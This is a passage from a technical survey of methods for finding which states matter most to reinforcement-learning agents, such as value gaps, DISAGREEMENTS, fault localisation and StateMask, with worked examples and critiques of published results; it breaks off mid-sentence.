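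The test environment was a small gridworld with a pool of lava surrounded by slippery squares. It had 196 states, counting the direction the agent faces. For a policy trained from a single starting position, 33 lookups were enough to classify all the states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing states at random required looking up nearly all of them. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where safety was possible. This fits the earlier evidence that broader training makes a policy's untested actions more reliable.

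The model of a drone flying between buildings had 25,517 states. The method showed that policies designed to be safe could still fail in strong wind. At the two highest noise levels, the drone behaved unsafely from 15 and 775 states where a safe choice existed. With the least wind, ranking the states cut the total time from about 30 minutes to four and a half.

The largest test was the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranked states and tested only a fifth of each group. If any tested state failed, they counted the whole group as unsafe. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but lost the guarantee, because a group can pass even if one of its untested states is dangerous.

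The gaps are also guaranteed to be exact only for the model, so they may be wrong for the real task if, for example, the model's wind is gentler than real wind. The current method requires a policy that always takes the same action in a given state.

### Finding irrelevant states in recorded data

In medicine and education, researchers often have neither a model nor permission to experiment, only records of past decisions. Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, look for states that don't matter in such records. They call a state irrelevant if

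Q(s,a) is the same for every action a

where the values assume that the policy under evaluation acts afterwards. In other words, the state's gap is zero with that policy as the continuation policy. J would be relevant when evaluating P1 and irrelevant when evaluating a policy that goes forward in both L and R.

Shen and colleagues aim to estimate how well a new policy would do from episodes that an old policy produced. The standard method, importance sampling, divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action at each step by the old policy's probability, then multiplies these ratios together to get the episode's weight. Over many steps, the product varies greatly. After 50 steps with a ratio of 0.9, for example, the weight is 0.005. They leave out the ratios from irrelevant states, which add noise but no information.

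To decide which states are irrelevant, they collect the rewards that followed each visit to a state and weight them as above. They split the results into two groups, depending on whether the new policy was more likely than the old one to take the recorded action, and compare the groups' averages with a Welch t-test. If the difference is not significant, they treat the state as irrelevant.

The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated return in four tasks. In the gridworld, the agent wanders along a corridor for a while before making the choices that determine its reward. The "weighted" method is a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights.

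| Task | Ordinary, all states | Ordinary, relevant states only | Weighted, all states | Weighted, relevant states only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 6.9 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Gridworld with less wandering | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Cart Pole | 10,211 | 3,986 | 1,086 | 809 |
| Lunar Lander | 771 | 55 | 24.1 | 25.7 |

Leaving out states helped most where episodes varied in length for reasons unrelated to the reward. It made the estimates worse in the second gridworld, where there was less noise to remove. In the first gridworld, the estimates became more consistent but further from the truth on average. The true return was about 4.3, and the average estimate fell from 3.5 with all states to 1.3 with only the relevant ones. This drop suggests that the test had discarded states that mattered.

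The test treats every state as irrelevant until the data show otherwise, so a rarely visited state will usually look irrelevant. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 and the true difference in mean return between the two groups of actions is 2, a test at the usual 5% level needs about 390 visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Shen and colleagues used only 25 episodes in the gridworlds and 50 in the other tasks. Combining more than two actions into two groups can also hide a difference if a good action and a bad one end up in the same group.

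The states that the test did flag make sense. In Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land upright, it picked out moments when the craft was tilting but could still recover. States where the craft had tilted too far tended to count as irrelevant, because the craft would probably crash whatever it did. A low score there means that the decision that mattered came earlier, not that the situation is harmless.

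### Multiplying the gap by closeness to the goal

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, argue that the gap alone misses whether an agent is getting anywhere. They multiply it by a second term:

importance(s) = [maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)] × |V(s) / V(final state)|

An episode's score is the average over its steps. This second term gave more consistent results than the alternatives tested, including one based on low entropy.

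They collected episodes from throughout an agent's training, so that they had both good and bad attempts, and looked at the five that each score ranked highest. In Lunar Lander, the episodes chosen by the gap alone had an average reward of 117, and all of them ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. Adding the second term raised the average reward to 207 and cut the average length to 319 steps. The entropy version did little better than the gap alone, with a reward of 121. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm as fast as possible, the new score shortened the average episode only from 70.0 steps to 68.8.

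The score is clearly better at picking successful episodes from the Lunar Lander collection, but that doesn't mean it is better at finding important states. The second term is larger where the agent expects more reward, so it favours episodes that are going well, and the evaluation then measures how well they went. The term can also give an important state a score of zero. In R, the one state where P1 is about to make a mistake, P1 goes back and earns nothing, so V(R) is 0 and R's importance is 0 × 10 = 0.

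The term also doesn't always measure closeness to the goal. In Acrobot, every step gives a reward of -1 until the arm reaches its target, so with accurate values, V(s) is far below zero at the start and close to zero near the end. The ratio is largest when the agent is furthest from the goal, the opposite of what Clifford F and colleagues intend.

The final step of their method reveals more about individual decisions. They take the top-ranked episode, return to each state in it, forbid the action the agent took, and let the agent continue from there. For the episode the new score selected, every such change worsened the result, giving a longer episode in Acrobot and a lower reward in Lunar Lander. For the episode the gap alone selected, some changes improved the result. With a fully trained agent, most episodes are almost equally good and ranking them reveals little, so the researchers propose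 looking for the few critical states within a single episode instead.

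## Comparing two agents where they disagree

Someone choosing between two trained agents could watch a HIGHLIGHTS video of each, made from the states with the largest action-value gaps. If both agents are good, the videos may show similar situations and the same correct actions, even if the agents behave very differently elsewhere. If the videos show different situations, the viewer can't tell what either agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

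*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposed showing both agents in the same states. Its algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, finds states where the two agents choose different actions, lets each agent continue from there, and selects the cases where the states they end up in differ most in value. It compares only two agents, so the result doesn't depend on which agents are in a large comparison set.

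### Following both branches

The algorithm needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. One agent, the leader, controls the run, and the other is the "disagreer". Each agent always takes the action with the highest value by its own estimates.

1. Start an episode and let the leader play.
2. In every state, look up the action the disagreer would take.
3. If the two actions differ, record the state and let the disagreer play from there for h steps.
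4. Return to the recorded state and let the leader continue. Its own next h steps form the second branch.
5. Do this for ten episodes.
6. Score every pair of branches and keep five high-scoring pairs that are not too similar.
7. Swap the two agents' roles and repeat the whole process, because the leader determines which states come up.

Amitai and Amir set h to 5 in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and to 10 in a highway driving simulator. Each clip also shows the moments before the disagreement.

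To keep the clips varied, the algorithm allows no two to start or end in the same state, and any two may share at most three states in Frogger or five on the highway. It also drops a pair of branches if both agents pass through the same next-to-last state.

### Scoring a disagreement

The simplest scores use only the state where the agents disagree. One such score adds up how much each agent expects to lose by taking the other's action:

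state-level score = [Q_L(s, a_L) − Q_L(s, a_D)] + [Q_D(s, a_D) − Q_D(s, a_L)]

L is the leader and D is the disagreer. Amitai and Amir considered a single state insufficient for judging a disagreement because both agents' estimates may be wrong. In their example, one agent would overtake a car on the left and the other on the right. Each rates the other's choice as poor, so the state-level score is high. But a few steps later, both have passed the car and reached the same position, so the disagreement made almost no difference.

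They used a last-state score instead:

last-state score = |V(end of leader's branch) − V(end of disagreer's branch)|

The value V of an end state is the sum of the two agents' values for it. Since one agent's values may run into the thousands while the other's stay below ten, the algorithm first rescales each agent's action values to between 0 and 1:

Q′ = (Q − lowest Q) / (highest Q − lowest Q)

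An agent's value for a state is then its highest Q′ there. Suppose the leader's action values range from 0 to 200 and the disagreer's from −50 to 50. The leader values the two end states at 150 and 50, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The disagreer values them at 30 and 10, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.6. Adding the two agents' rescaled values gives 1.55 for the first end state and 0.85 for the second, so the score is the difference, 0.70.

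Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) report in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* that the last-state score was the most efficient of the branch comparisons tried for DISAGREEMENTS. But the rescaling is sensitive to extreme values. If the leader valued one disastrous action at −10,000, its values for the two end states would become 0.995 and 0.985, and the small difference between them would hardly affect the comparison.

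Adding the two agents' values also hides some conflicts. If the disagreer valued the end states at −20 and 30, its rescaled values would be 0.3 and 0.8. Both totals would be 1.05 and the score would be 0, although each agent values the end state of its own branch much more highly than the other's. The score is high when the agents agree about which end state is better, so it is more suitable for finding differences in skill than differences in preferences.

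### Whether the videos help people choose

The first experiment used three Frogger agents. The expert averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a limited view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the training averaged 50,000. Amitai and Amir recruited 74 people online and asked each of them to compare all three pairs of agents. One group watched a HIGHLIGHTS video of each agent, with states selected by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. The other group watched two DISAGREEMENTS videos per pair, one with each agent leading. Participants earned 10 cents each time they chose the better agent.

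The DISAGREEMENTS group made the correct choice significantly more often than the HIGHLIGHTS group for all three pairs (p < 0.0001 for both pairs that included the expert, p = 0.018 for the other). The HIGHLIGHTS group did poorly, perhaps partly because one clip showed the expert jumping back and forth between logs, which made it look indecisive. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in satisfaction with the videos.

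The correct answer for the third pair is less certain than for the others, since the 5,000-point difference comes from averages over only ten games per agent. DISAGREEMENTS videos also show both agents on the same screen, so the improvement might come from the display and not from the choice of states. A third group watching randomly chosen disagreements would have separated the two effects.

In the second experiment, 45 people compared highway agents with different rewards. One agent was rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from other cars, and a third for speed and driving in the right-hand lane. Everyone saw both kinds of video and answered questions about which agent showed more of a given trait.

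DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one of the two pairs tested (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. For the other pair, it did worse on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). The clips showed the clear-lane agent with no cars in its lane, so it drove fast and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

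Most participants rated the two methods as equally beneficial. Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for showing differences in behaviour, but finding no significant difference between the methods with 45 participants is weak evidence for that.

A later study, *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), kept the display the same and varied only the situation shown. Participants corrected an agent's actions in a gridworld with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed another pre-trained policy that matched the corrections better. Three groups then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided whether to accept the change. One group saw the board they had just given feedback on, another saw a random board, and the third saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth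 group saw no comparison and got every update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

The group that saw the largest differences was best at picking the policy with the higher average score over 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, this group chose correctly 72.7% of the time. The group that saw the feedback board again chose correctly 42.0% of the time, which is below chance, so they often accepted harmful updates. Seeing the feedback board again was better for judging that board alone. When the update was an improvement, 89.8% of those judgments were correct, compared with 77.7% for the group that saw the largest differences. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly.

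This is good evidence that well-chosen contrasts help people, beyond the effect of seeing two agents together, but it doesn't test the last-state score, because Solomon and colleagues chose whole boards by the policies' true scores. A system that already has those scores can tell the user which policy is better. The board with the largest difference could also mislead, since a policy that is worse on average may win by a wide margin on one board.

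### Differences in preference

A cautious driver and a fast one may both be competent. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, collect pairs of branches in the same way as DISAGREEMENTS but try to keep only the disagreements that come from different preferences. A disagreement has to meet three conditions:

- **Confidence:** The method converts each agent's action values in the state into shares proportional to exp(Q) and takes the largest share. The average of the two agents' largest shares must exceed 0.8.
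- **Similar starting values:** The agents' rescaled values for the state must differ by less than 0.1.
- **Similar outcomes:** After up to ten steps, each agent values the end of its own branch. These two values must also differ by less than 0.1.

The third condition is meant to remove differences in skill. If two agents assign the same value to a state but one then ends up in a state it values much less, that agent probably played worse. Each agent evaluates only its own final state, so the method can keep the conflicts that cancel out in the last-state score.

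Gajcin and colleagues tested this on a car that has to merge into a lane occupied by another car. A safety-oriented policy slows down and merges behind the other car. They trained other policies with the same rewards plus a reward for progress along the road, and compared each with the safety-oriented policy over 1,000 episodes.

| Weight on progress | Where the policy merges | Disagreements with the safe policy | Preference-based |
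|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | behind | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | in front | 2,779 | 182 |
| 3 | in front | 2,464 | 216 |
| 4 | in front | 2,756 | 927 |

The method found differences in preference only where the policies merged differently. It also found none in eight control comparisons, each with 1,843 to 3,000 disagreements. In four of them, both policies had the same rewards and the same amount of training. In the other four, one policy had a tenth of the training and never learned the task.

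The controls may be weaker than they look. Five of the eight average almost exactly two or three disagreements per episode, so their episodes were probably nearly identical. A result of zero out of 2,000 could then come from the same two decisions repeated 1,000 times.

The method describes a preference by comparing the features of the end states and reporting those whose averages differ significantly. On average, the safe policy ended up less far along the road and at a lower speed, which makes sense. It also ended up with a larger steering angle, which would mean little to most users. Repeated episodes are a problem here too, because they make small differences look statistically significant.

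The confidence condition requires only an average above 0.8, so one agent can have a share of 1 and the other only 0.61. The condition also depends on the scale of the rewards, as a raw action-value gap does. If the best of five actions is ahead of four equal alternatives by 0.5, its share is 0.29. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises the share to 0.97. Rescaling the values to between 0 and 1 first would not work with this threshold, because the largest possible share with five actions would be 0.40.

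An incompetent agent can also meet all three conditions if it is confident enough in its wrong estimates. In the four-state task, suppose P3 goes back in L because it estimates that going back earns 10 and going forward earns 0, while P1 has the opposite estimates. Both are confident and value L equally, and the episode ends after either action, so the outcomes have equal value too. The method would classify P3's mistake as a preference. The undertrained policies in the merging test had not learned any useful strategy, so the test doesn't show how the method handles an agent that is mostly competent but consistently makes one mistake.

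### What the branches miss

Following the branches solves one problem the disagreement score had with free-choice states. The next table lists every disagreement that comes up when P1 is paired with each of the other policies. It uses the actual return on each branch, instead of the agents' estimates, to show the ideal case.

| Pair | State | Leader | P1's branch | Other branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
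| P1 and P2 | J | either | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| P1 and P2 | L | P1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| P1 and P2 | R | P2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| P1 and P3 | L | either | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| P1 and P4 | J | either | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The harmless disagreement between P1 and P2 at J drops out, and U never comes up, because no leader can enter it.

For P1 and P4, J still gets the full difference of 10 because of the mistake they share in R, as it did under the performance-difference identity. Each branch follows a different policy to its end, so the score includes everything the two agents do after the disagreement. An agent could choose the better action but make a mistake two steps later, and its earlier choice would then look wrong.

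Clips can also show an agent making mistakes that it never makes when it plays alone, as the rows for L and R show in the comparison of P1 and P2. P2 would make the mistake of going back in L, but it gets there only when P1 leads. Showing both sets of clips makes the comparison fairer to both agents but doesn't remove these artificial mistakes. Marking the states that the agent that disagrees with the leader also enters on its own would help.

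If each agent expects 10 from the action it would take in L or R, the last-state score would be 0 in every row of the table. One step after J, both agents value L and R equally, even though P4 is about to earn nothing in R. One step after L or R, the episode is over, so there is no future reward to value. The score excludes rewards collected along the way, including the 10 that one agent has just earned. Adding those rewards to the value of the end state, on the same scale, would correct the scores for L and R.

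At J, correcting the score would also require a longer branch. Amitai and colleagues explain that if the branch is too short, the difference has no time to appear, and if it is too long, later states have more influence on the result. They used seven steps in a highway simulator, where DISAGREEMENTS had used ten. Running the comparison at several lengths would show whether the ranking of disagreements depends on the length.

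Rare situations are easy to miss because each agent leads only ten episodes. In a task with random events, one branch can end better than the other by luck, so each disagreement needs several pairs of branches.

Even with enough runs, the last-state score relies on each agent's estimates for states that only the other agent normally reaches, and these estimates are often unreliable. Adding a good estimate to a bad one doesn't correct the bad one. Playing both branches to the end of the episode and comparing the actual returns would avoid the estimates but take more computation. That works for Frogger, where everyone can agree on the score. For the highway agents, the returns depend on how much someone values speed over distance from other cars, so the user has to decide that before using the returns to judge which agent drives better.

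## Changing the action in a state and observing the outcome

A researcher can override a policy's action in some states and check whether the episode still succeeds. Unlike comparing two agents where they disagree, this doesn't require a second agent. It requires a simulator and a substitute action, but not action values or access to the policy's network.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Decisions can depend on each other, so overriding them one at a time may not be enough, and even 20 states form more than a million sets (2²⁰). Pouget and colleagues avoid testing every set by overriding decisions at random and looking for patterns in the results.

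### Treating decisions like lines of code

Their method comes from software testing, where programmers call it fault localisation. When a program fails some of its tests, they record which lines of code ran in each test. A line that ran in most of the failing tests but few of the passing ones is a likely place for the bug. Pouget and colleagues apply the same idea to a policy's decisions:

1. Choose a default action and a test of success, such as earning at least 200 points.
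2. Run an episode. Each time the policy enters a new state, override its action with the default action with a fixed probability. If the policy returns to that state in the same episode, make the same choice again.
3. Label the run a pass or a fail.
4. After many runs, count how many passed and failed with the policy's own action in each state, and how many passed and failed with the default action there.
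5. Turn each state's four counts into a score and rank the states.

In the main experiments, the default action was to repeat the previous action. The probability of an override was 0.4 in CartPole (the pole-balancing task) and 0.2 elsewhere. The ranking used 1,000 runs for each Atari game and 5,000 for CartPole and for MiniGrid, a gridworld where the agent has to find a gap in a wall. Atari games have too many distinct screens to score separately, so Pouget and colleagues grouped them by shrinking each screen to 18 by 14 greyscale pixels.

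Fault localisation works best with a balanced mix of passes and fails, so they adjusted the success threshold to produce one. They acknowledge that a decision will then look unimportant if it only helps earn points beyond the threshold.

The method can override actions only in states that a run enters, so an unreachable state like U gets the lowest possible score. But overrides can push the agent off its usual route, so the method also scores some states off that route, such as R for P1.

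The Ochiai formula is one of four that Pouget and colleagues use to combine the counts. Let KP and KF be the numbers of passing and failing runs that kept the policy's action in a state, and DP and DF the numbers that took the default action there. Then

Ochiai score = KP / √((KP + DP) × (KP + KF))

The next table applies it to invented counts for three states, each of which appeared in 100 runs. It also includes the Tarantula score, another of the four formulas, which compares the share of passing runs that kept the policy's action with the share of failing runs that did:

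Tarantula score = [KP/(KP + DP)] / [KP/(KP + DP) + KF/(KF + DF)]

| State | KP | KF | DP | DF | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 12 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| C | 76 | 4 | 19 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

In A, the default action cuts the pass rate from 75% to 10%, and the Ochiai score is 60/√(62 × 80) = 0.85. In B, the default action only cuts the pass rate from 62.5% to 60%, and the score is lower.

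C has the highest Ochiai score, although the pass rate there is 95% with either action. Nearly every run that reaches C succeeds, perhaps because C is one step from the goal, and this high pass rate raises the Ochiai score for the policy's action. The Tarantula score for C is correctly 0.5, meaning no association, because 80% of the passing runs and 80% of the failing runs kept the policy's action there.

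The formulas above swap passes and fails relative to the printed versions. With the counts as Pouget and colleagues define them, the printed Ochiai formula would give B 0.54 and A 0.36, ranking the less important decision higher. Their published map of MiniGrid has high scores where the agent needs to turn and low scores where it walks straight ahead, so they probably made the same swap in their actual calculation.

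### The pruning test

Nobody knows the true importance of each decision in a large task, so Pouget and colleagues tested the ranking indirectly. They built pruned policies, which keep the original policy's actions in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They looked for the smallest share of top-ranked states that recovered 90% of the original performance. For comparison, they did the same with states ranked at random.

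The table gives results for seven of the tasks. "Steps" is the smallest share of time steps in which the original policy had to act.

| Task | States kept (%) | Steps (%) | States kept, random ranking (%) | Steps, random ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31 | 22 | 65 | 69 |
| Breakout | 10 | 54 | 100 | 99 |
| Pong | 21 | 42 | 79 | 78 |
| MiniGrid | 49 | 76 | 99 | 98 |
| Krull | 75 | 35 | 99 | 98 |
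| Demon Attack | 20 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Phoenix | 30 | 97 | 92 | 92 |

The percentage of states and the percentage of steps in which the policy acts are both necessary because agents visit some states far more often than others. In Demon Attack, the policy's action was kept in only 20% of states, but those states made up 98% of steps. In Krull, the policy's action was kept in most states, but those states made up only about a third of steps.

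This weakness makes ranking states by visit frequency seem to do well when the measure is the share of states, because a few common states account for most of the policy's decisions. When the measure is the share of steps, this ranking does much worse than fault localisation, because it uses the original policy on as many steps as possible.

The conjecture that few decisions matter also looks weaker when measured by the share of steps. Pruned policies recovered 90% of the original performance in 17 of the 23 Atari games in the main experiment, but in 13 of those 17, the original policy still had to act in at least 84% of steps. Breakout was the only task where a pruned policy reached that level while taking the default action in 90% of states. The evidence that the default action can replace most of a policy's decisions is good for CartPole, Pong and Krull, but weak for most of the other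 games.

### Choices that favour the ranking

The results for fault localisation use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point. That makes sense for someone who wants a simpler policy and can try all four, but it favours fault localisation over the random ranking, which gets no such choice. If four equally good rankings had independent measurement errors, the best of them would look about one standard error better than it was. Most of the gaps in the share of states kept are far too large for this to explain. In Phoenix, however, the random ranking did slightly better by share of steps despite this advantage.

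Restoring more of the policy's actions can also make a pruned policy worse, by leading the agent to states where important decisions still use the default action. The published curves don't show these drops because each point is the best result achieved with that share of states or fewer. This is reasonable for finding the simplest policy that works, but it hides how unreliably performance may improve as more actions are restored.

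In six Atari games, the pruned policy never recovered 90% of the original performance, even with the original policy's action restored in every ranked state. In Boxing, it recovered only 30%. About 75% of the states it visited there had not come up during the ranking, and it took the default action in all of them. Such a result is weak evidence about which decisions matter. Pouget and colleagues suggest running the ranking for longer, grouping states better, or keeping the original policy's action in unranked states. They tried better grouping in Breakout, using only the positions of the ball and paddle. This lowered the share of steps that needed the original policy's action from 54% to 41%, but raised the share of states that needed it from 10% to 40%.

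Some results changed considerably when the default action was random instead of a repeat of the previous action. In CartPole, the share of steps in which the policy had to act rose from 22% to 61%. The random ranking needed 72%, so fault localisation's advantage over it shrank from 47 points to 11. In Pong, the share rose from 42% to 96%, more than the 89% the random ranking needed. In Berzerk, Q*bert and River Raid, the policy no longer recovered 90% of its performance.

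Pouget and colleagues hold that the choice of default action doesn't affect their conclusions, because the difference was small in most games. This is fair when fault localisation is compared with random rankings by share of states, since it still needed fewer states in every task where it recovered 90%. But the number of decisions that matter does depend on the default action, because a score from this method measures how much better the policy's action is than one particular substitute.

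In CartPole, for example, a pole leaning left and a pole leaning right get the same score when the default action is to repeat the previous one, because both the task and that default are symmetrical. If the default were always to push right, it would help when the pole leans right and harm when it leans left, so the two states would need separate scores.

### Decisions that depend on each other

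Suppose that in the four-state task, the default action is the available action that the policy does not choose, and a run passes if it earns 10. P1 goes left at J and forward in L, and would go back if it were in R.

| Where P1's action changes | What the agent does | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | left, forward | 10 |
| J | right, back | 0 |
| L | left, back | 0 |
| R | left, forward | 10 |
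| J and R | right, forward | 10 |

Changing J and R together makes P1 succeed by the other route. If we changed only one decision at a time, we would miss this and conclude that J is vital and R is irrelevant.

Random overrides do sometimes change both. With an override probability of 0.2, 100 runs would produce these counts on average:

| State | KP | KF | DP | DF | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
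| J | 64 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 0.87 |
| L | 64 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1.00 |
| R | 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0.00 |

L ranks first and J second. R scores 0 because keeping P1's action there always leads to failure. This score is correct if the goal is to find the decisions P1 should keep, but it puts P1's only mistake at the bottom of the list, next to U.

J's score also depends on how often the method overrides other decisions. When the override probability is 0.2, the pass rate is 80% for runs that turn left at J and 20% for runs that turn right. When it is 0.5, the pass rate is 50% either way, because half of the runs that turn right also correct the mistake in R. J would then look like a free-choice state. The score changes because the continuation policy is P1 with some of its decisions overridden, rather than P1 itself.

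The pruning test can also mislead here. An agent that takes the default action everywhere goes right and then forward, and earns 10, so by this test P1 would need none of its own decisions. Restoring P1's action only at J would cut the return to 0, because the agent would turn left and then go back in L. Restoring P1's action at L as well would bring the return back to 10. A curve of the best result so far would stay at 10 throughout.

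### Ranking groups of states

In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2024) try to find decisions that matter together. They suspect that no single state is very important in a complex task, and that the policy's success comes from combinations of decisions.

One method collects two sets of runs. In the first, it overrides the policy's action in most states and, for the runs that still succeed, records the states where it kept the policy's action. In the second, it overrides the action in only a few states and, for the runs that fail, records those states. A state is a good candidate for being important if keeping the policy's action there helps when almost all other actions are changed, or if changing it does harm when almost all others are kept.

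For each run, the method rescales the reward R to between 0 and 1 and gives each recorded state a weight, which is R² in the first set and R² − 1 in the second. A state where the method kept the policy's action in a run with a reward of 0.9 gets 0.81, and a state where it overrode the action in a run with a reward of 0.1 gets −0.99. The method then reduces the weights of states that appear in many runs.

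Principal component analysis finds combinations of states whose weights vary together. The states that contribute most to each combination form a cluster. The method then runs the policy keeping only one cluster at a time and ranks the clusters by the resulting reward.

Levin and Chockler tested three versions, based on the first set of runs, the second set, or both. In the Atari game Bowling, all three recovered most of the reward with fewer states than fault localisation, but needed more states than a ranking by visit frequency. One version needed a smaller share of steps than visit frequency to reach 80% of the reward, but a larger share to reach 95%. In Krull, all three versions again needed fewer states than fault localisation, and one needed the smallest share of steps of any method.

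The method seemed best suited to Bowling and Krull. In many other games, it beat either fault localisation or visit frequency but not both. The clusters also had an advantage in the comparison because the method ranks them by running pruned policies, which the evaluation also uses. Levin and Chockler recommend trying several methods, which is sensible because none was consistently best.

In the four-state task, the first set of runs would record that J and L were both kept in a successful run, and the decisions in those two states do depend on each other. It would miss the dependence between J and R, because when the method overrides both, the run succeeds with no states kept and there is nothing to record.

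### Changing one action at a time

McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, take a simpler approach. They change the action at a single time step and let the policy make every other decision itself. The causal effect of taking action a in state s is

C(s,a) = expected return with a − average expected return with a random action in its place

Both returns count rewards from the start of the episode. For P1, the effect at J is 10 − (10 + 0)/2 = 5, because a random action is equally likely to be left or right. The effect is also 5 in L, and it is 0 in R and U, which P1 never enters. Where a policy takes the best action, the effect equals the best-minus-average gap multiplied by how often the policy enters the state. The researcher measures it from actual runs instead of using the agent's value estimates.

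The continuation policy here is always P1, so J's score no longer depends on how often a method overrides other decisions. But for the same reason, the method can't detect that changing J and R together would be harmless. McNamee and Chockler leave combinations of actions to future work.

McNamee and Chockler tested the ranking in 20 MiniGrid tasks where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. Pruned policies based on the ranking performed about as well as those based on fault localisation. McNamee and Chockler argue that their score is still preferable because it is easier to interpret. This is fair, because a loss of five points of return means more to most people than an Ochiai score of 0.87. But they tested only one kind of gridworld, so we don't know whether the two methods would perform equally well in a complex game.

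### Learning where random actions do no harm

Random overrides waste many runs on combinations that obviously fail. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second neural network, the mask, to choose the overrides. In every state, the mask either lets the agent act or replaces its action with a random different one. Training looks for a mask that minimises

|return of the masked agent − return of the original agent|

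with a bonus for overriding more often. A state is important if the mask is likely to leave the agent's action alone there.

In Pong, for example, the mask can replace the agent's actions with random ones while the ball travels towards the opponent, because the paddle's movements don't matter yet. It keeps the agent's actions when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle. Cheng and colleagues use the absolute difference in return because some random actions might help a weak agent, and the goal is to explain the agent's performance, not to improve it. When they trained masks to maximise the return instead, the explanations of poorly trained agents were less accurate.

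Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals' by 5.17% on average, with differences from 0% in CartPole to 14.98% in the card game DouDizhu. A small difference alone doesn't show that the mask works, because a mask that never overrides anything would leave the returns unchanged. The bonus is supposed to prevent this, but Cheng and colleagues set it to zero in five of the ten games, including CartPole.

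Their fidelity test is more informative. It takes a recorded episode and selects the steps with the highest importance scores, from the top 10% to the top 40%. It finds the longest unbroken sequence among them, replays the episode up to that point, takes random actions for the length of the sequence, and lets the agent finish. The score is

fidelity = log(|change in reward| / largest possible change) − log(length of sequence / length of episode)

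Suppose random actions in 10 steps of a 100-step episode change the reward by half of the maximum. The fidelity is then log(0.5) − log(0.1) = 1.61. If random actions in only 2 steps change the reward by a fifth of the maximum, the fidelity is log(0.2) − log(0.02) = 2.30. The score measures the change per step, so a short sequence with a modest effect can score higher than a longer one with a large effect.

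StateMask had the highest fidelity in all ten games. Its competitors were EDGE, which fits a statistical model to recorded episodes, and two methods based on the agent's values. One of those, LazyMDP, uses the best-minus-average gap. Cheng and colleagues also attacked the agents at the 10% of steps that each method ranked highest. The attacks lowered the agent's winning rate by these amounts, in percentage points:

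| Game | StateMask | EDGE | LazyMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| Breakthrough | 88.7 | 6.5 | 18.9 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 33.3 | 22.6 |
| Kick-and-Defend | 28.4 | 10.5 | 28.3 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

The advantage is very large in the board game Breakthrough but too small to be meaningful in Connect 4. In the penalty shootout Kick-and-Defend, the advantage over LazyMDP is also too small to be meaningful. The StarCraft II results varied by 7 to 14 points between repeats, so the differences there could also be due to chance.

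These are good results, though the tests suit StateMask. It is trained to find where random actions do harm, and the fidelity test measures the same thing. The action-value gap was not designed for this purpose. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025), which presents a related method for several agents, also found a different order. It reports how much the reward drops when random actions replace the agents' own at the critical steps. In Pong and a driving task, the drop was 15% for the new method, 13% for EDGE and 12% for StateMask. EDGE was thus slightly ahead of StateMask, whereas Cheng and colleagues had found a clear lead for StateMask in Pong.

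Cheng and colleagues also asked 41 people which method's highlighted moments best matched their intuition about a game. Of these, 71% chose StateMask when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was weaker. A method can match people's intuition and still be wrong about which states matter, particularly when the agent plays in ways people don't expect. Retraining agents from the critical steps onwards raised winning rates, but by at most 2.5 points in any of the four games in the main comparison.

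Cheng and colleagues mention that StateMask may miss states whose effects cancel out, as those of J and R do in P1. If the mask overrides both, P1 goes right and forward and still earns 10. This solution earns the largest possible bonus because it overrides every step. J then looks unimportant, and the agent never enters L, so nothing in training makes the mask's score there meaningful.

A mask that overrides nothing also preserves the return. If training starts close to that solution, overriding J or L alone makes the result worse, so the mask may stay there and make both J and L look essential. Cheng and colleagues' convergence argument guarantees only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Two training runs could therefore give opposite explanations of the same policy. Training several masks and comparing them would reveal the problem.

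### How many mistakes a state tolerates

In some states, an agent can recover from one wrong action but not from five in a row. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *APPRENTICE*, measure this directly. They train an agent to play nine browser games from screenshots, with a hand-written program for each game as the expert. Unlike the agent, the expert can read the game's internal state.

To score a state, they first define the worst action as the reverse of the expert's. If the expert would press a key, the worst action is not to press it. They repeat the worst action for n steps in a simulator, let the expert take over, and check whether the game is still running after a fixed time. The slack σ is the largest n, up to a limit, from which the expert can recover. The criticality of the state is

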